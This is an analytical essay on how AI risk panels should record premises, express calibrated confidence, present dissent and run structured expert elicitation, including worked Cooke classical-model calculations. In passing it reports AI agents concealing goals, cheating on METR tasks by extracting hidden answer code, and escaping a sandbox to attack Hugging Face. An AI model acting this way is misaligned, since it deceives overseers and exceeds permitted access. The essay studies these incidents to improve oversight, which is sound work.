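| Premise | The time horizon of the leading models doubles about every seven months |
| Evidence | METR's measurements since 2019; mostly software tasks with clear success criteria; possibly faster growth since 2024 |
| Confidence | Medium |
| Owner | A named member who has tested AI agents |
| Date | 30 April 2025, with a check every six months |
| Reopening event | METR or another independent tester publishes a doubling time below five months, or reports that its tasks can no longer measure the newest models |

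In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the calculation with 228 tasks instead of 170, including 31 of eight hours or longer instead of 14. For models released since 2024, the estimated doubling time fell from 109 days to 89. Other 2026 estimates are longer, and the usual figure is now about four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also gives this figure but wrongly attributes it to METR's original plot.

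If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) a year. With a doubling time of seven months, it grows about 3.3 times in one year and about 11 times in two; with a doubling time of four months, it grows 8 times and 64 times. The January figure of 89 days would imply growth of about 17 times in a year, so a panel would have to choose carefully which models and tasks to include in a calculation.

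Starting from 110-minute tasks in April 2025, models would reach tasks that take a person a working month (about 160 hours) in January 2029 at the slower rate and in June 2027 at the faster one. The advice that rules for supervising agents could wait until 2028 would have looked safe at the slower rate. At the faster rate, the rules would arrive at least half a year after the agents they were meant to cover. METR's January result would have led the advisory body to reconsider that advice, along with any recommendation to review safeguards every two years or to let staff check agents' work by reading a sample of their logs. Other advice, such as how to screen orders for synthetic DNA, could have stayed as it was.

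The UN panel's preliminary report includes the same premise in its summary. According to the United Nations, one study found that the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. Over two years, that range implies anywhere from 11-fold to 64-fold growth, and a government would need different safeguards at each end. A register would have shown which findings held at both.

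The other reopening event in the entry has also happened. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of them. On 8 May, METR added a warning to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. Seven weeks later, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer.

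On 20 November METR updated its plot, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also warns that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. A panel should revisit its premise when a reading is given only as "more than 16 hours". The measuring instrument has reached its limit, so the panel knows less about the current rate than before and should be less confident, even if the recorded doubling time stays the same.

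The new results also suggest that the panel should record separately how fast agents improve on well-defined tasks and how far that improvement carries over to messy ones. METR asked models to design evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do on real research. He finds that between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. METR itself has cautioned that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. People who agree about the doubling time may still disagree about how far the improvement carries over, which matters more for advice on whether AI will soon automate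 AI research.

That advice also depends on how much AI already speeds up its own development. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded on 5 November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that both figures were very uncertain and that the true speed-up could be between 1.3 and 3 times. This is weak evidence for a new policy, but it is enough reason for the panel to reconsider an earlier assumption, which takes only a meeting.

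The evidence field should also name who produced the evidence and any conditions on their work. The UN panel's preliminary report warns against relying on developers' assessments of their own systems, yet Tucker and colleagues found that the report's claims about capabilities, including the estimated doubling time, draw heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. METR is not a developer, but it depends on developers for access, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

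Individuals can reconsider their own assumptions in public without a panel. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member wrote in March 2026 that they no longer thought it likely that agents would still be failing half the time at 24-hour tasks by the end of the year. The new guess was a time horizon of more than 100 hours. Because the earlier forecast was on record, readers could see how large the revision was and what had prompted it.

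### Calibrated language and traceable accounts

"Medium" confidence means little unless everyone on a panel uses the word in the same way. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has the best-known system. Its authors rate their confidence in a finding from very low to very high, based on the amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and how far experts agree. Where they can estimate a probability, they also use terms with fixed meanings. "Virtually certain" means at least 99 per cent, "very likely" at least 90, "likely" at least 66, "unlikely" at most 33, "very unlikely" at most 10 and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1.

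The authors must also provide a traceable account, a written explanation of how they got from the evidence to the rating. The InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, called for this in 2010, when it reviewed the IPCC's procedures after the discovery of a false claim about how soon Himalayan glaciers would disappear. It found that authors had expressed high confidence in some statements with little evidence behind them. An AI panel might explain that its members had only medium confidence in a company's monitoring because two of the three tests came from the company and all three used an older model. Another expert could then object to a particular step in the reasoning.

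Readers often misunderstand words for probability even when authors use them consistently. In 2009, David Budescu and colleagues asked volunteers what probabilities sentences from an IPCC report conveyed. The answers differed markedly from the official definitions, even among volunteers who had the definitions in front of them. A larger study by Budescu's group in 2014, covering 24 countries and 17 languages, found that people read the terms as closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers next to the words reduced the error in every sample but did not remove it.

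The remedy takes almost no effort, and an AI panel should adopt it from the start. The IPCC's scale would need a further change for catastrophic risk, because its lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers every probability from 1 per cent down to zero. A 1 per cent chance of mass death would justify very expensive precautions, but a one-in-a-billion chance probably would not.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

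Anyone who claims a risk of one in a billion must also consider the chance of a mistake in the argument for that number, which is usually far greater. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out the consequences in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The total risk is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound, plus the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed. Safety reports usually give only P(X|A), the risk if the argument is sound.

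Suppose P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, is one in a billion. Suppose one such argument in a thousand is flawed, and a catastrophe would follow in one in a thousand of the flawed cases. The total risk is then (10^−9 × 0.999) + (10^−3 × 10^−3), or about one in a million. This is about a thousand times the stated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. A better calculation that reduced P(X|A) to one in a trillion would hardly change the total, but an independent check that halved the chance of a flaw would roughly halve it.

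An argument can be flawed because its theory is false, its model omits something that matters, or its calculations contain a mistake. Ord and colleagues mention Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The bomb's designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one of the two isotopes of lithium in it would not take part in the reaction. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

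Their main case is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator that the European physics laboratory CERN switched on in 2008. Some people feared that its collisions would create tiny black holes that would grow and swallow the Earth. A 2003 safety review had relied mainly on the prediction that such black holes would evaporate almost at once. Most physicists believe this, but nobody has observed the evaporation.

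Another argument relied on cosmic rays, which have struck the Earth for billions of years without destroying it, often with more energy than the collider can produce. However, a black hole made by a cosmic ray would pass straight through the planet, whereas some of those made in a collider might be slow enough for gravity to trap. In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano addressed this objection by looking at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast black holes. These stars have survived for a very long time, so black holes of this kind either do not form or do no harm on any timescale that matters. CERN's new safety review, published the same year, used their argument.

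The collider has since run for years without incident, as nearly every physicist expected. Both reviews concluded that it was safe, but their reasoning differed. A reader who saw only the conclusions would not have known that critics had found a gap and that others had closed it. The later case is also stronger because its arguments depend on different premises. If two arguments each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws were independent, the chance that both were flawed would be one in a million. Real flaws are rarely independent, and here the same community of physicists checked both arguments and relied on much of the same theory.

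A sceptic can fairly object that nobody knows P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. A flaw in the argument doesn't make the danger real, and the formula could make almost any activity look alarming given a large enough number. Ord and colleagues do not claim that the collider was dangerous. Their formula is most useful for limiting the confidence an argument can justify, and a panel that rejects their illustrative numbers should have to supply its own.

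Assuming that only one argument in a thousand is flawed looks optimistic for AI, given how OpenAI's sandbox failed before the attack on Hugging Face. If one in ten were flawed, and one flawed case in a hundred led to disaster, the risk would be about one in a thousand, even if the developer had calculated a far smaller risk by assuming the sandbox was sound. An assumption register helps because it lists the premises that could cause an argument to fail.

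### Ways of presenting disagreement

Experts who read the same register may still disagree about how likely a premise is to fail. A panel can present their disagreement in several ways.

| Method | What readers learn | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus text | What nearly all members accept | Vague wording can hide a dispute |
| Confidence range | How far apart the estimates are | Two opposed camps look like general uncertainty |
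| Named dissent | Who disagrees, and why | One member can seem to count for as much as all the others |
| Competing chapters | Each camp's full reasoning | Equal space suggests equal support |

When members' estimates range widely, the average can mislead. If five members put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and five put it at 20 per cent, the average is about 10 per cent, which nobody on the panel believes. A minister needs to know that the panel is split into two groups and which premise divides them.

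The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out procedures for the *International AI Safety Report*. The report must state where experts agree, and where and why they disagree. The chair and secretariat try to reach consensus among the advisory panel's members, whom governments nominate. If they fail, the chair decides. Panel members who still disagree with the near-final version may have their views noted in footnotes or an appendix.

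The procedures allow a government's nominee to record a dissent, but do not offer that option to the scientists who write the report. They covered only the two versions of the first report planned for 2024. Since the chair already has the final say, extending the option to the scientists would not slow the report down much.

The UN panel has a mandate to document both scientific consensus and disagreement. In the preliminary report, its members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings (presumably meaning "unanimous"), and the United Nations adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. This would be a fair description of any text by 40 people, but it does not show which points members disputed or how many disputed them. A sentence on child safety that all 40 accept would look the same as one on loss of control that 15 reject. Tucker and colleagues want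 the panel to state what level of agreement counts as consensus and how it handles minority positions.

The panel did better in its September 2026 brief on the Hugging Face incident. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the brief separates what the incident shows from what might happen with more capable agents. It makes no prediction of a severe loss of control, and the panel does not treat the lack of one as evidence that agents will remain controllable. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports that Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, made the same distinction between what scientists know and what can be "plausibly extrapolated", on which scientists still disagree.

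This separation works well for forecasts, but experts also disagree about what caused the incident. The panel's press release gives two explanations. One is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity. The other, which the panel considers more serious, is that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) accepts only something like the first explanation. It argues that the system did what its makers had built it to do, and that the remedy is to hold companies liable. Both sides start from the same log files, so the panel would need to report separately what happened, why it happened and what could follow.

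The brief also contains little detail about the experts' disagreement on the worst outcomes. Tucker and colleagues quote its statement that some experts consider human extinction plausible while others dismiss it as highly unlikely, and that "no reliable estimate" of the likelihood exists. The brief does not include how many experts hold each view or what evidence would change their minds. Short competing chapters would suit this question because the two groups disagree about a whole chain of premises, which a footnote would be too short to explain.

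The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans to post updates to its *Thematic Brief on AI Agents* on the brief's web page and list earlier versions below them. Readers will be able to see what changed, but they will know why only if the panel tells them. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* calls for the panel to use a repeatable method, so that governments can compare risks from one year to the next. If members kept the wording of each premise fixed between reports, readers could easily see changes in the members' confidence.

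### Whether dissent lets ministers choose the answer they like

Officials often worry that if a panel shows its disagreements, a government will follow whichever expert supports what it already wants to do. This does happen. In 1976, the CIA let a group of outside experts, known as Team B, write a competing assessment of Soviet military strength. Team B's estimates were more alarming than the agency's, and opponents of arms control cited them for years, though later evidence showed that many were exaggerated.

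Visible dissent can also mislead the public. In a study of "false balance" in journalism, Derek Koehler (2016) showed volunteers how many economists took each side on a series of questions. Some volunteers also read a comment from one economist on each side. These volunteers were worse than the rest at distinguishing questions on which economists largely agreed from questions that split them, although everyone had seen the same numbers. A panel that printed one optimist's and one pessimist's chapter at equal length could have a similar effect on its readers. Because stating the numbers on each side would not be enough, the panel should also give each view space roughly in proportion to its support.

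Ministers can still choose the view they prefer when a report hides dissent, and choosing may be easier because they can present that view as everyone's. In October 2002, a classified American intelligence estimate recorded that the State Department's analysts were not persuaded by the evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The version released to the public left out the names of the dissenting agencies and many of the qualifications, which made the case for war look stronger. A minister who dislikes a unanimous report can also look for experts outside the panel.

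A better safeguard is to make the decision-maker's choice between majority and minority advice visible. Members of the American reactor safeguards committee can attach their own comments to its letters, so the regulator reads the objection alongside the majority's reasons. If ministers also have a duty to reply, a minister who sides with a minority has to explain which of the majority's premises is wrong. Dissenters should have to fill in the same register as everyone else. Suppose a member of an AI panel thought that new rules could wait because the growth in time horizons would level off by the end of 2027. If growth continued into 2028, that member's reopening event would have occurred, and a minister who had relied on the member's advice would have to reconsider the decision to wait.

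## How structured expert elicitation works

An entry in an assumption register needs a level of confidence, and a forecast needs a probability. If a panel chooses a figure by discussing it until everyone accepts it, the result may depend more on how the discussion went than on what the members know.

One reason is anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay close to the first number people hear. In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which volunteers watched a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and then estimated what percentage of UN members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 per cent among those who saw 10 and 45 per cent among those who saw 65. A chair who opens a meeting with "I'd say about 5 per cent" has at least thought about the question, so members have more reason to stay near that figure than the volunteers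 had to stay near the number on the wheel.

Members also defer to rank. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) lists halo effects and dominating personalities among the drawbacks of putting all the experts in one room. A halo effect occurs when success in one field makes people trust someone's judgement in another. For example, a celebrated computer scientist might sway a panel on how fast an engineered virus would spread.

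Discussion also does little to correct overconfidence if most of the participants are overconfident. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) reviewed 530 experts who had stated how uncertain they were about questions from their own fields, such as volcanoes, air traffic and food poisoning. When these statements were compared with the true answers, about three quarters of the experts failed a conventional statistical test at the 5 per cent level.

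Finally, members may be answering different questions. When asked for the chance of an AI catastrophe, one member may think of a thousand deaths before 2030 and another of human extinction this century. Both could answer 5 per cent and still hold very different views of the risk.

Structured expert elicitation deals with these problems by fixing in advance what the experts estimate, when they may talk to each other, and how the organiser combines their answers. It can't supply knowledge that none of the experts has.

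### The procedure, step by step

The organiser first defines a quantity that could be measured in principle. Cooke and colleagues recommend describing a thought experiment, a measurement that is possible but impractical. The organiser of an AI panel might ask: "In how many separate incidents during 2027 will an AI agent under test at a frontier developer reach the open internet without permission, counting every incident that an investigator with full access to the company's logs would find?" Incidents that companies report to the EU's AI Office would be easier to count, but experts would then have to forecast how honestly companies report as well as how the agents behave.

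Large questions usually need to be broken into parts, because a specialist can often say something useful about one part without having any idea of the total. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks into the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.

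The organiser next chooses experts who between them cover the relevant fields. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that panels in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 had between 4 and 21 members. Hanea and Nane strongly encourage a dry run, in which one or two specialists check whether the questions are clear and how long they take. Those specialists can't join the panel, because they have seen the test questions.

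Training comes next, because few experts are used to expressing their uncertainty in numbers. Most studies ask for three quantiles, which the true value should have a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below, respectively. The first and third mark the ends of the expert's 90 per cent range.

Giving quantiles is harder than it sounds, especially for small numbers. Hanea and Nane imagine an expert estimating how many of ten healthy coral reefs will become diseased, whose best guess is one. The only lower whole number is zero, but a 5 per cent quantile of zero implies a one-in-twenty chance of a negative number of diseased reefs. A question about AI incidents at a single company could cause the same problem. The organiser could reduce it by asking about the whole industry over several years. Experts can practise giving quantiles on unrelated questions, such as tomorrow's weather.

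Each expert then answers in private, often in an interview with a facilitator, so that other people's estimates don't anchor their own. In many procedures, the experts next compare their estimates and reasons, usually without seeing who gave which estimate, because one of them may know of a test that the others haven't read about. They then revise their estimates in private, so they can change their minds without the embarrassment of doing so in front of colleagues.

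The organiser combines the answers by a rule chosen beforehand, then records the questions, the individual estimates, the experts' reasons and the rule. Many published studies list the participants but label the estimates "Expert 1", "Expert 2" and so on. An AI panel could do the same, which would protect its members as unattributed minutes do.

### Four methods compared

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes a process in which experts make independent estimates and write down their reasons, and a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of where they agree and what the outliers think. The experts then revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the estimates converge. A study with three rounds typically takes three to four months. Anonymity removes the effect of rank, but experts can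 anchor on the summary, and estimates may converge because dissenters are tired of explaining their views.

The IDEA protocol, which researchers in Australia developed largely for conservation and biosecurity, is named after its steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts research the question and make a first private estimate, giving the lowest and highest plausible values before their best guess. They then discuss the anonymous results directly with each other and make a second private estimate. The organiser combines the second estimates mathematically. Murray and colleagues, who use IDEA, call it a modified Delphi. Unlike a standard Delphi, it does not try to bring the experts to agreement.

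The Sheffield elicitation framework, or SHELF, aims for a single probability distribution. Experts first write down their own judgements and then discuss them with a facilitator. Because they seldom end up agreeing, the facilitator asks them to settle on what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. If nine experts dismissed a danger and one gave a good reason to take it seriously, the observer would consider that reason. The experts can therefore agree on a distribution that none of them would have chosen alone. But because they work together in one room, rank and force of personality can affect the result, and nobody can check whether they have judged the observer's beliefs correctly, since the observer is imaginary.

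The mathematician Roger Cooke developed his classical model at Delft in the Netherlands in the 1980s. It tests experts on seed questions, whose answers the organiser knows or soon will, and gives more weight to the answers of those who do well. Under what Cooke calls rational consensus, the experts must accept the scoring method before they know who will benefit from it, but they do not have to agree on the result.

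| Method | How experts exchange views | Where the final estimate comes from | Test of the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous written summaries, over several rounds | Estimates after the last round, often their median | Not usually |
| IDEA | One discussion between two private estimates | A mathematical combination, usually an average | Optional |
| SHELF | Discussion led by a facilitator | The group's agreed view of a rational impartial observer | Not usually |
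| Classical model | Often only before the elicitation, to clarify the questions | An average weighted by performance | Required |

An organiser can combine the methods, for example by holding IDEA's discussion and then using Cooke's weights. The most important choice is whether to test the experts, because without a test the organiser has to assume that eminent people judge their own uncertainty accurately.

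### Cooke's mathematics

The usefulness of the scores depends on the seed questions. Hanea and Nane prefer questions from the same field whose answers will appear soon after the elicitation. For a panel on vaccination in 2030, for instance, the organiser might ask about figures in a World Health Organization report due the following month. An AI panel could ask its members to predict the time horizon that METR will measure for a new model. Questions that test only memory are unsuitable, because the aim is to find out how well people judge their own uncertainty.

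Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions. Robert Clemen, a leading critic of the method, suggested it probably needs more than ten, according to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020). Hanea and Nane argue for at least 15.

The formulas below follow Cooke, in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*. An expert's three quantiles divide the possible answers to each question into four intervals. If the expert judges uncertainty well, the shares of true answers that fall in these intervals should, over many questions, approach

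p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

Let s be the shares that the organiser observes over N seed questions. The distance between s and p is measured by the statistic

2N × Σ s ln(s/p),

where the sum runs over the four intervals, and an empty interval contributes nothing. The statistic is zero when s equals p and grows as the two diverge. For an expert whose quantiles are right, and with many independent questions, it approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. There are three because the four shares must add up to one, which fixes the last. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would, by bad luck, get a statistic at least as large as the one observed. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

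With N = 20, perfect counts would be 1, 9, 9 and 1. Expert A's counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2, so the observed shares are 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. The two outer intervals together contribute 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05), or 0.139, and the two inner ones contribute 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45), or −0.094. Multiplying their sum, 0.0444, by 40 gives a statistic of about 1.78. A well-calibrated expert would do this badly or worse 62 per cent of the time, so A's calibration is 0.62.

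Expert B gets 5, 5, 5 and 5. Ten of the twenty answers fell outside B's 90 per cent ranges, when only two should have. The statistic is about 20.4 and the calibration score about 0.00014.

Calibration alone would reward an expert who gave sensible but uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke adds an information score. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's quantiles and the true answer, and usually extends it by 10 per cent at each end. The expert's score on that question is

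Σ p ln(p/r),

where r is the fraction of the whole range that each interval covers. The information score is the average over all the questions. An expert who spread the probability evenly over the whole range would score zero.

For instance, if the range runs from 0 to 100, expert A, with quantiles of 30, 50 and 70, gets an information score of 0.55, and expert B, with quantiles of 40, 50 and 60, gets 1.15. B's interval is half as wide as A's, which roughly doubles the score. In an ordinary committee, B might well have seemed the better expert because B's estimates are more precise.

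The weight of each expert is the product of the two scores, provided that calibration reaches a cut-off, α:

weight = calibration × information if calibration ≥ α, and 0 otherwise.

The analyst tries different values of α, scores each resulting combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the value whose combination scores best. The table assumes the information scores above are the experts' averages.

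| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four intervals | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Statistic | 1.78 | 20.4 |
| Calibration | 0.62 | 0.00014 |
| Information | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Calibration × information | 0.34 | 0.00016 |
| Share of the weight without a cut-off | 99.95% | 0.05% |
| Share with a cut-off of 0.05 | 100% | 0 |
| Share under equal weighting | 50% | 50% |

If A thought there was a 10 per cent chance of more than ten escapes next year and B thought it was 60 per cent, equal weighting would give 35 per cent. Performance weighting would give 10 per cent, because B's opinion would have practically no effect. Calibration scores often differ by factors of thousands, while information scores differ by a factor of two or three, so calibration nearly always decides the weights. In 12 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, one common form of performance weighting gave all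 the weight to a single expert. A government that had appointed a panel of 40 scientists might find that result hard to justify.

The calibration score is also less precise than its decimal places suggest. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave the same 90 per cent ranges on ten questions. One scored 0.83 and the other only 0.39, because the second expert got four medians exactly right and an exact match counts as falling in the interval below the median. Hanea and Nane advise treating any score above about 0.05 as good and ignoring small differences. Cooke's formula, however, would give one of these experts about twice the weight of the other.

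Cooke and colleagues warn against combining experts' judgements by averaging their quantiles, which is easy and common. If one expert's 90 per cent range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging their probabilities keeps both original ranges in the result. In one American study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200, and the average of their middle estimates was 533. Combining their full distributions before taking the median gave a figure close to 200, even with equal weights.

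### Tests of performance weighting

Performance weighting beat equal weighting on the seed questions in 32 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies. This is weak evidence, because the analyst had used the same questions to set the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) adds that such comparisons score the methods by calibration times information, the same formula that set the weights.

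Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested the method out of sample, on questions not used to set the weights. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others, and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable to performance weighting would occur about one time in five. Other researchers later extended the test to 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weighting, then to 40 and found no significant advantage.

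Colson and Cooke reply that the test is unfair because removing a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight when the combination is tested on that question. They give the example of two experts, one who puts a coin's chance of landing heads at 80 per cent and one who puts it at 20 per cent. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts deserve equal weight, and their average correctly gives each side a 50 per cent chance. But if an analyst removes one tail from the record, the first expert's weight rises to four fifths, and their weighted average gives the missing tail only a 32 per cent chance.

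Their own test used 80 per cent of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to compare the methods, repeating this for every possible split (45 splits for ten questions). Performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would have a probability of about 0.001 if there were no real difference between the methods. When Cooke and colleagues extended the test to 49 studies, performance weighting did better in 42, for which the corresponding probability is about two in ten million.

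Performance weighting won these comparisons because its ranges were much narrower, and so more informative. On the new questions, performance-weighted combinations had an average calibration of 0.43 and equally weighted ones 0.54, while a perfect assessor would average 0.5. Cooke's score rewards the narrower ranges enough to outweigh the small loss of calibration. Whether a user should accept this trade depends on the decision. A narrower range helps a hospital ordering next month's vaccines, but a government worried about catastrophe cares most about extreme outcomes, and could lose more from a range that wrongly excludes one than it gains from precision. An AI panel that uses performance weights should therefore publish the equally weighted result as well.

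Some of the evidence does not depend on Cooke's own score. Colson and Cooke cite an earlier analysis of about 75 million out-of-sample predictions from older studies, in which the middle estimate from performance weighting was closer to the truth 74 per cent of the time. These predictions reuse the same few thousand answers in different combinations, so the result is less firm than the huge number makes it look.

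Performance weighting would be pointless if the differences between experts were just luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the real members' answers to create a thousand imaginary panels for each study. If luck explained the scores, the real panel's average calibration should have exceeded that of 95 per cent of the imaginary panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that luck alone might still explain the scores in about a fifth of the studies.

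Even if some experts are better than others, a short test can pick the wrong ones. In a 2018 study of melting ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 seed questions, which gave 560 ways of choosing 13 questions to set the experts' weights. Eight experts received some weight in at least one of these versions, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100% depending on which three questions the researchers left out.

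Clemen also asked whether the scoring gives experts a reason to report their honest beliefs on every question. Cooke has proved that honesty maximises an expert's expected score in the long run, but a real elicitation is short. An expert whose 90 per cent ranges contained all twenty true values, ten on each side of the median, would have a calibration score of only 0.24. If one true value fell below its range and another fell above, the score would rise to 1. An expert who thought their ranges were too wide could therefore gain by deliberately giving two absurd answers. This would be risky, and the interviewer might notice. Publishing individual answers would make it easier to catch.

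A newer objection is that the chi-squared calculation treats seed questions as independent when some may be related. Questions about the same quantity in several countries, for example, may share a cause, so one unusual event can make a good expert miss them all. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, found that in the worst simulations the usual score rejected 68 per cent of perfectly calibrated experts instead of the intended 5 per cent. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. These estimates depend on how the model represents the links between questions.

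Seed questions about AI are especially likely to be correlated. Ten questions about next year's benchmark scores all depend on how fast the models improve, so they may carry only as much information as two or three independent questions. In the worked example, if the 20 questions were equivalent to only 12 independent ones, the statistics would shrink by two fifths. Expert B's calibration would rise from 0.00014 to about 0.007, and B's share of the weight, with no cut-off, would rise from 0.05 per cent to nearly 2 per cent. B would still have very little influence. Seed questions are most dependable for identifying badly overconfident experts, and much less reliable for ranking competent ones.

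### Elicitation in nuclear safety

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, used elicitation on a large scale in NUREG-1150, its 1990 study of severe accidents at five American nuclear power plants. Engineers had hardly any records of how a containment building behaves when the reactor core inside it melts. Reviewers criticised a 1987 draft for using expert opinion too informally and with too little explanation, so the NRC's contractors adopted a stricter procedure.

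The experts came to a first meeting for training in probability and a briefing on the questions. They then had several months to do their own calculations, which they presented to each other at a second meeting. Afterwards, specialists in elicitation interviewed each of them separately, and the analysts averaged their answers with equal weights. The experts could check the written account of their reasoning. The study covered hundreds of quantities and took years, as Lorenz and Fritz point out, but readers could trace a number in the final risk estimate back to the people who supplied it.

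When experts are weighted equally, one very high estimate can dominate the average. In the 1980s, two American organisations separately estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States. Their averages differed widely for many sites, partly because one expert on ground shaking in one of the studies gave much higher estimates than the rest. If five experts put the yearly chance of a disaster at one in a million and a sixth puts it at one in a thousand, the average is about one in 6,000, and more than 99 per cent of it comes from the sixth expert. Estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe can differ by this much, so if a panel published only the average, that figure would mostly reflect the estimate of its most worried member.

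To settle the dispute, the NRC, the Department of Energy and the electricity industry's research institute set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, known as SSHAC. It reported in 1997 that the main pitfalls in such studies were procedural. Its remedy was to separate three roles:

- A proponent argues for a particular model or theory.
- An evaluator examines all the competing models, including ones the evaluator dislikes, and judges how well the data support each.
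- An integrator turns those judgements into a single distribution that covers the full range of views informed specialists could defend.

One person may take more than one role, but must make clear which role they are in at any time. For example, a seismologist can defend her own theory in the morning and judge it alongside its rivals in the afternoon. The outlier in the earlier study would have had to defend his estimate before colleagues, who could give it little weight if they explained why. This approach addresses the problem through criticism of the arguments, whereas Cooke's method tests the experts themselves.

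SSHAC set out four levels of study, so that the effort would match how important and how disputed the question was. At Level 1, a small team works from published research. At Level 2, it also contacts the proponents. Level 3 adds workshops where proponents debate in front of the evaluators. At Level 4, several evaluators each produce their own distribution, and a facilitator combines them.

The team must document the data and models it considered, including those it rejected, and justify the weight it gave each one. At the two highest levels, independent reviewers follow the project from the beginning and state in writing whether the team considered the full range of views and explained its choices. Reviewers who join only at the end can criticise a conclusion, but by then it is usually too late to add a missing expert.

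These roles would also let an AI panel hear from developers' staff without making them members. An engineer from OpenAI could argue, as a proponent, that the company's new sandbox is secure, while evaluators with no stake in the company decided how probable that was. The evaluators would need to understand sandboxes well enough to challenge the engineer.

Time is a greater obstacle, because the higher SSHAC levels usually take years. That is acceptable for studying geological faults but far too slow for AI models. A panel could do a Level 2 study in a few weeks and save the higher levels' workshops for questions that outlast any one model, such as how often safeguards fail when attackers have time to study them.

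Lorenz and Fritz propose a faster alternative, in which language models play the experts and the facilitator in a Delphi study. In their tests, which mostly concerned cybersecurity, the models' estimates followed the known answers closely. But the models' plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark, so they should not replace calibrated human ranges. A panel would also rely on systems built by companies whose products it was assessing. Such a study is cheap to repeat, though, and could help an organiser find badly worded questions before putting them to human experts.

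## What elicitation has found about AI risk, and how far to trust it

Researchers have applied several of these procedures to AI. In the largest recent study, experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks at least 10 per cent likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years. How much weight a government should give this result depends on how the study defined "catastrophic", who answered, and whether anyone could check the answers.

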